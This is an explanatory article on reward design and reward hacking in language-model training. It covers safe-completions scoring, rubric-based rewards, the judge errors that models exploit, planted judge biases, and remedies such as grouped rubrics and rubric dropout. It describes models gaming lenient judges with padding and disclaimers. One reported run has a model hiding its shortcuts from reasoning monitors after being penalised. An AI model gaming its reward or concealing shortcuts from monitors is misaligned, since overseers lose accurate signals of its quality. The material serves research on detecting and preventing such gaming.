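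Safe-completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, score the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two reward models, which are models that output a score, each give the answer a number between 0 and 1:

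- The safety score s is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's content rules and 0 if it breaks them severely or clearly. Borderline and minor breaches get values in between.
- The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user's wider goals in another way, for instance through a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives.

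The reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, r = h × s. A dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that a model that refuses everything is safe. Under this formula, though, a bare refusal earns very little. Multiplying the scores therefore removes the incentive to do nothing, which led the hospital robot to park in the basement.

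Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the matched pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and were built to differ only in their safety training. The other pair was two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the information could serve either purpose). It then marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

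In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other prompts. The helpfulness of safe answers rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. In the product pair, GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was also more helpful on all three kinds of prompts.

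Part of the gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal gets 1 and a refusal with some safety education gets 2, so a model can gain a point by adding safety education, without doing any more of what the user asked.

The researchers also had a model rate how harmful the unsafe answers were. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This share can fall just because a model gives a larger number of mildly unsafe answers, but GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts.

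Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grading. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's content rules.

| Measure | Matched pair: refusals | Matched pair: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The number of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of their four safety ratings, fell by a third in the matched pair and by half in the product pair.

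### The incentive for minor breaches

The reward formula still allows compensation. Suppose a user asks a dual-use question and the two reward models score four possible answers as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, severe breach | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General overview, no breach | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Full answer, minor breach | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

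The answer with the minor breach gets the highest reward, so training favours it over the overview that breaks no rules. More generally, a fully helpful answer that breaks a rule gets a higher reward than the best answer that breaks none whenever the first answer's safety score is higher than the second's helpfulness score.

This incentive follows from the formula, but Yuan and colleagues don't report it as a failure or test for it directly. One of their results would fit it. On malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing, the safe-completion model in the matched pair broke the rules slightly more often than the refusal-trained one, and the researchers think the additional failures were probably minor. A small difference in one category could easily have other causes.

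The strength of the incentive depends on the reward models' scores. If the overview scored 0.8 for helpfulness instead of 0.6, the minor breach would no longer get the higher reward. Giving credit for good alternatives therefore makes the model safer as well as more helpful. Scoring minor breaches at 0.5 would also remove the incentive in this example, but it would return wherever the best answer without a breach scored below 0.5.

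Mistakes by the safety model can have a similar effect on severe breaches. Suppose it misses the danger in 30% of the answers that contain full instructions and gives those a safety score of 1. Answers with full instructions then receive an average reward of 0.3, which is less than the overview but three times as much as a bare refusal. A model that hadn't yet learned to write good overviews would get more reward by answering in full than by refusing.

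### Rewards from rubrics

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the basic rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores for individual criteria. Developers usually subtract from this reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's answers become less like those of the model it started from. Some developers apply one fixed list of principles to every answer, while others generate new criteria for each question. The survey covers uses in chat, reasoning, tool-using agents, images and audio.

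Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which weights can be positive, for things an answer should contain, or negative, for things it should avoid. The judge reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The reward is

(weights of the positive criteria met + sizes of the negative weights avoided) ÷ (sum of the sizes of all weights)

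Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The rubric gives a response 5 points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for listing three warning signs, and 2 for suggesting that the patient ask a pharmacist. It deducts 2 points for stating a wrong maximum dose.

| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short: explains the risk, suggests a pharmacist | (5 + 2 + 2) ÷ 12 | 0.75 |
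| Long: meets all three positive criteria, but gives a wrong dose | (5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 12 | 0.83 |
| Blank page | 2 ÷ 12 | 0.17 |

The long answer scores higher even though its wrong dose could hurt someone. If the wrong dose had a weight of −4, the short answer would score higher, 0.79 to 0.71, so whoever sets the weights decides which errors an answer can make up for. The blank page gets some points because it does not contain the error.

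Developers don't all treat negative criteria this way. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for an undesirable statement and gives no credit for leaving it out. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same answers by HealthBench's method and their own. An untrained model got 0.212 by HealthBench's method and 0.474 by theirs, and a trained one got 0.308 and 0.539. The trained model scored higher by both methods, but scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

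The total score is graded, but each criterion is pass-fail. If a criterion is worth 3 points and requires three warning signs, an answer that lists only two should get no points. A lenient judge may still award all 3, so the reward depends on the judge as well as the rubric.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a weak judge and a strong one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a fairly small open model. It was trained on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, and the rubrics affected it only through the rewards, since they were not shown to it during training. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Pairing each judge with each subject gave four training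 runs with otherwise identical settings.

To check the training judges, the researchers used a reference panel of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel marked answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training. If the training judge's reward rises and the panel's doesn't, the extra reward comes from differences in how the two mark answers.

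They summarise these differences in an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions, and the training judge and the panel marked the answers. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 8, the rate is 40%.

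The table shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers, how often it credited a criterion that the majority rejected, and the exploitation rate during training.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrongly credited, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly credited, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
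| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of what the judge newly credited. The pattern didn't depend on model size. Versions with two and four times as many parameters also started near 39% in medicine and climbed by about 25 points.

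These rates are much higher than the judges' overall error rates because they cover only newly credited criteria. A criterion that the answer clearly meets at every check is never newly credited, while a borderline one that the judge credits on and off can count several times. The 39% at the start therefore doesn't mean that the model had already learned to fool the judge.

The increase is more informative, though it has two possible causes. The model may have produced more answers that mislead the judge, or it may have run out of genuine improvements, which would leave mostly errors among the new credits. The weak judge's reward kept rising until about the end of training, which suggests the first cause, because if improvements had run out, that reward should have levelled off along with the panel's. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36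 by step 450. With the strong judge, the judge's and the panel's rewards stayed close together.

HealthBench results, which none of these judges scored, show the same pattern. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their figures is 19%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Even the model trained with the weak judge ended well above its starting score, so the training still helped overall, as measured by the physicians' rubrics.

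The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong judge 80 and the weak judge about 75. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts as well as the panel members did, some of its supposed errors may be the panel's. This is less likely when the panel's rejection is unanimous, but all three members could make the same mistake. The researchers had only enough computing power for one training run in each setting, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

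### Three kinds of judge error

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these cases into three groups. The examples in the table come from the ibuprofen question.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The rubric requires three warning signs, and the answer lists two |
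| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The answer says to "be careful" with ibuprofen, and the judge infers the warning about blood pressure |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer discusses blood pressure in general but not the effect of ibuprofen |

In the largest subgroup, 32.9% of all cases, the judges credited a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, even though their instructions told them to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. In the next largest, 21.1% of cases, they credited answers that were merely on the right topic.

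The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect the limits of marking by rubric rather than the blind spots of one model. The evidence is limited because OpenAI made both judges and the models that described and classified the errors.

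The stable proportions suggest that the model didn't discover a single trick. Length may explain part of the increase. With the weak judge, the average medical answer grew to 4.1 times its original length, compared with 2.8 times with the strong judge. A longer answer touches on more of a rubric's topics, so it gives a lenient judge more near misses to credit.

### A warning signal without a judge

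Having three leading models mark every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. From these probabilities, researchers can calculate how likely the model is to write a given answer.

At each check, they show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to a question. They calculate the average log-probability per token of those answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The self-internalization gap is the value without the rubric minus the value with it. For example, if the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. A typical token is then e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, times as probable without the rubric as with it. As the model learns to write such answers without the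 rubric, the gap moves towards 0.

The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped closing midway or widened again. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, and the correlation between the two measures was between 0.91 and 0.97. Developers could have used the gap to decide when to stop, whereas relying on the weak judge's own reward would have led them to continue.

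The gap works as a signal because the panel consistently rates answers written with the rubric highly. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on medical questions when it was given the rubric, while training with the weak judge never brought it above 0.38 without one. But if the rubric omits something important, answers that follow it can get worse in that respect while the gap continues to close.

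### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem in their strong-judge runs. They compared the untrained model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model they had trained with the strong judge. The three panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they rated the answers without the rubrics. The table gives their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

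| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because the rubrics reward an answer mostly for what it includes. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

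During training, the share of criteria rewarding added content that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which raised the total score by about 13 points out of 100. The share of criteria for avoiding unwanted content that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by about 0.2 points. Even if the model had broken all the criteria for avoiding unwanted content, it would have lost only 4.4 points, a third of what it gained by adding content.

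Safety disclaimers, which a model can append to almost any answer, showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims, apparently because it made more claims in total. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. These are correlations, and the researchers did not vary the rubrics to test the cause.

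The ratings without a rubric were not entirely neutral either, because the instructions had the panel rate conciseness separately and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The trained model's weakness closely matched that description of a long answer with errors, so the instructions probably lowered its overall rating, and different ones might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

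A stronger judge reduced the problem. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without the rubric, and by its ratings, training with the weak judge lowered quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31. If these ratings reflect what users want, all four runs count as gaming under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because each trained model did worse than the one it started from.

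### Planting a bias in the judge

Studies of real judges have to infer what the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by giving the judge a known bias. They used the reward

clean score + α × b

An ordinary judge with a rubric gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a specific format. The researchers set α to 0.5 in the main experiments and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and HealthBench.

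Wang and colleagues dated the start of gaming to the step at which the biased reward had clearly diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Six of the eight runs reached that point. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the specific format in medicine, which they think were too rare there for the model to discover in time.

The table shows the six runs and two comparison runs without a planted bias. The final score comes from IFBench, a separate test, for the instruction tasks and from HealthBench for medicine. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

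| Task | Planted preference | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | none | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | none | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medicine | blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
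| Medicine | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

All six models did worse than the one trained without a planted bias, and four did worse than before they were trained at all.

The odds ratio helps explain why some biases took longer to find. It compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. In both tasks, gaming began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in successful answers gets reinforced along with them, so the model produces it more often and soon finds the bonus. The same order held when they changed α to 0.3 or 1, but each task provides only three data points.

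Once gaming had begun, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the format bias, where the share of answers with the feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the value of α. This format was difficult for the model, which produced it correctly 66% of the time when the researchers asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

These experiments show that training can find and amplify a judge's bias, but the planted biases were large. A bonus of 0.5 for using a favoured word is large, given that Wang and colleagues count a clean score above 0.5 as success. Real judges have several biases, which are probably weaker, so gaming could start much later or progress less visibly.

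A second judge may share the bias. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the instruction model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that such habits also raise scores from the model that compares the answers. A developer who relied on this test would have preferred the model that gamed its reward.

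### Finding gaming in the records

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training records to find when gaming began. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that the model may have learned, measures how often it appears, and narrows down when it became common. The best version's estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total, or 20 per run on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps in total, depending on the underlying model. Since all six runs contained gaming, these totals don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

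Two simpler monitors, which examined each training step separately, missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Wang and colleagues explain that a single answer can look fluent and harmless, so the shortcut becomes visible only when someone compares answers from different stages of training.

Training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning can also make monitors that read it less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the small Google training run mentioned at the start, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Mentions of cheating in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was not part of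 any production model, according to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng quotes.

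## Changes to rubric scoring tested against gaming

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed the gaming of rubrics on judges that give too much credit and on rubrics that leave things out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the damage comes from adding up the scores for the criteria. Its researchers kept the wording of the criteria, changed how those scores were combined, and trained the same models again.

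### Higher coverage, worse answers

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with rubrics of about 30 criteria each. The standard reward was a weighted sum of the criteria an answer met. They then scored the trained models on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage, the figure published work usually reports, is the score on criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these asks whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers for both scores. It agreed with the physicians' verdicts collected in HealthBench almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65).

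Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers attribute this to the weighted sum, which gives a fixed reward for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. If pᵢ is the probability that an answer meets criterion i, the expected reward is the sum of each pᵢ times that criterion's share of the total weight. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care can therefore add as much reward as reminding them to drink fluids. The first takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while the second is easy, so the model learns to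 get the easy points first. This is another case of compensation, in which meeting some of the 30 criteria makes up for failing others.

### Length, judge, data and drift

The researchers tested four other explanations, including answer length. They halved the length limit during training, which made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness hardly changed, at 27.1. This doesn't completely rule out length, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

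Appropriateness fell after training regardless of the judge, but the size of the fall varied. A judge from the same family as the training judge scored it at 78.0 before training and 69.8 after. GPT-5.6-luna, a much stricter judge, scored it at 33.7 before and 14.4 after.

The data don't seem to be the cause either. The researchers fine-tuned the untrained model to imitate answers released with the rubric collection, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench coverage matched that of the best model trained by reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other tests, including by 12 points on a hard science test for the 8B model.

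The main runs left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and the last change tested was to add it. A weak penalty lowered coverage without improving appropriateness. A strong one brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

### Grouping the criteria

The study's remedy, called ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

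reward = (total weight of the groups fully met) ÷ (total weight of all groups)

A group's weight is the sum of the sizes of its criteria's weights. For a negative criterion, meeting it means avoiding the fault.

The ibuprofen question from the previous section shows the effect. Its rubric gave 5 points for explaining the risk, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist, and subtracted 2 for a wrong dose. Suppose the first group contains the criteria for risk and dose, and the second contains those for warning signs and the pharmacist.

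| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Short: explains the risk, suggests a pharmacist | 0.75 | 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 |
| Long: meets all three positive criteria, but gives a wrong dose | 0.83 | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 |
| Blank page | 0.17 | 0 |

The short answer now scores highest and the blank one scores zero, but this result depends on how the designer groups the criteria. If the designer groups the risk with the warning signs and the dose with the pharmacist, the long answer scores 8 ÷ 12 and the short one only 4 ÷ 12.

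Grouping also changes what the model gains by improving on one criterion. If the criteria succeed or fail independently, the gain from a small rise in pᵢ is that rise multiplied by

(group's weight ÷ total weight) × (probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group)

Suppose a rubric has twelve equally weighted criteria, four of them in one group, and a model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of the four. Under a weighted sum, this always adds 0.1 ÷ 12, or about 0.008, to the expected score. With grouping, it adds about 0.024 if the model meets each of the other three 90% of the time, but only 0.003 if it meets one of those three just 10% of the time. Improving on an easy criterion therefore adds little until the model can also meet the hard ones in the same group.

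Grouping can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group, a sentence naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Before training starts, a language model sorts the criteria, rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds the clause.

In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combines 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The first group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent evaluation. However, ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so an answer that never tells this patient to see a doctor could earn 154 of the 233 points, or 66%, from the causes and tests alone.

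### What grouping recovered

The table gives the results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
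| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

ProRubric had higher coverage than the weighted sum and recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness, which left it 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the question-specific criteria.

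Partial credit for each group did about as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule, and so did having the judge read the whole list and give one mark from 1 to 10, so the strict rule doesn't seem to be what helped. At 8B, the single mark did slightly better than ProRubric (47.6 against 45.8). The researchers therefore don't claim that the strict rule is best. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points on its own. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

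*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about strict rules. Its method links criteria that depend on each other, so an answer gets less credit for using evidence if it gets the underlying facts wrong. With a strong link, a criterion keeps 20% of its credit when its prerequisite clearly fails. On 500 HealthBench questions, a model trained this way scored 62.9, against 56.7 for a weighted sum and 54.6 for a strict version that removed the credit entirely. A judge's mistake on one criterion does more damage when it also cancels credit for others. But these are rubric scores, so they can't show the kind of harm that the appropriateness score picked up.

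Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. When judges give each criterion a continuous score, the gap between a met and an unmet criterion is wider for some criteria than for others, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. This resembles the scale problem in robustness. Equalising the gaps made the rankings worse, even with the correct verdicts available. In one test, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a narrow gap also magnifies its noise. The researchers got better rankings by capping how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

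*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and tried four ways of weighting and nesting the criteria. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers stayed between 71.3% and 73.3%. This seems to count against changing the scoring formula to prevent gaming, but the paper compared finished answers, and small differences between formulas can matter much more in training. Also, none of the four methods required several criteria to be met together.

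The results are also compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests adding one fixed criterion to every rubric, requiring that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With a plain weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1. The new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so the comparison is biased in its favor. Even so, filling a gap in the rubric and changing the arithmetic each recovered about a third of the loss, and together they recovered about 60%.

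### Testing a reward before training

The same study includes a way to find out, with few resources, what a reward encourages. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them in ways a model gaming the reward might, and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
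| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rephrasing changed every reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its most important advice and added one medical term could score about 6 points higher. Under ProRubric, the same swap would leave the score roughly unchanged, which removes the incentive to make the swap but gives little incentive to keep the advice.

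A second version of the test added correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for, and ProRubric did not stop this material from raising scores. The researchers lengthened 35 medical answers in two comparable ways. Adding material at the end raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. This fits the training results, in which ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters.

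The researchers repeated the test in three other subjects. They also trained models there and scored them on four general criteria of appropriateness.

| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material | Appropriateness after weighted sum | Appropriateness after ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
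| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The first two columns are for the weighted sum before training, and the last two show the change from the untrained model. The test identified medicine as the subject most vulnerable to gaming. It would have given a false alarm about writing, where extra material raised the score a lot but the trained models still improved. The researchers can't yet explain that. An edit test measures which changes raise the reward, but someone still has to judge whether more of those changes would be bad. It also covers only the tricks its designers think of.

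### Rubric Dropout

When a rubric stays the same throughout training, a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can keep satisfying "well-organized" on every question. To counter this, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random part of each rubric at each training step, always keeping at least three criteria. All answers to the same question share the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still marks every criterion, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

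On average, randomly dropping criteria changes only the scale of the differences between answers, and GRPO removes that scale. The effect comes from the added noise, which is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the first is always 0 or 10, while the second is usually between 3 and 7. Broad improvements therefore give training a steadier signal than tricks that exploit one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism. The noise also affects good behaviour that depends on one criterion, such as sending a patient to hospital. The researchers suggest that some criteria could be exempt from dropout, but they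 haven't tried it.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the 8B medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

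| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The 8B science model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria left out. The peaks were mostly similar, so a developer who could tell when to stop would gain much less from dropout. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria was worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, also did worse than no change (27.0 against 28.2).

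Most of these figures come from single training runs. The only repeat was of the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which Yang, Guo and colleagues trained twice. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, though the science gains at 8B are large enough to be more convincing.

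A refinement called Block Dropout keeps or drops criteria that repeat each other as a group. If three criteria state the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Treating them as one block raises that to 50%. In the reported comparisons, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from one of two pairs of runs with the medical model, and in the other pair Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

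### Repairing the rubric first

Leaving out criteria at random can't fix a rubric that lacks a needed criterion. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing and vague criteria before training begins. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

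Their method, RubricArmor, has language models attack and repair each rubric in turn:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect, and describes the defect.
2. If the answer does get full marks, a quality judge who can't see the rubric checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the criteria.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria have survived.

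This repeats for up to seven rounds, but stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. The rubrics barely grew. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics could identify the better of two answers. Average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics to 77.1% with repaired ones, 3.1 points above the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects.

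They then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary user questions. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The models also improved on a hard set of HealthBench questions, although they had not been trained on medicine. The largest gain there was from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 29.6 for unrepaired rubrics.

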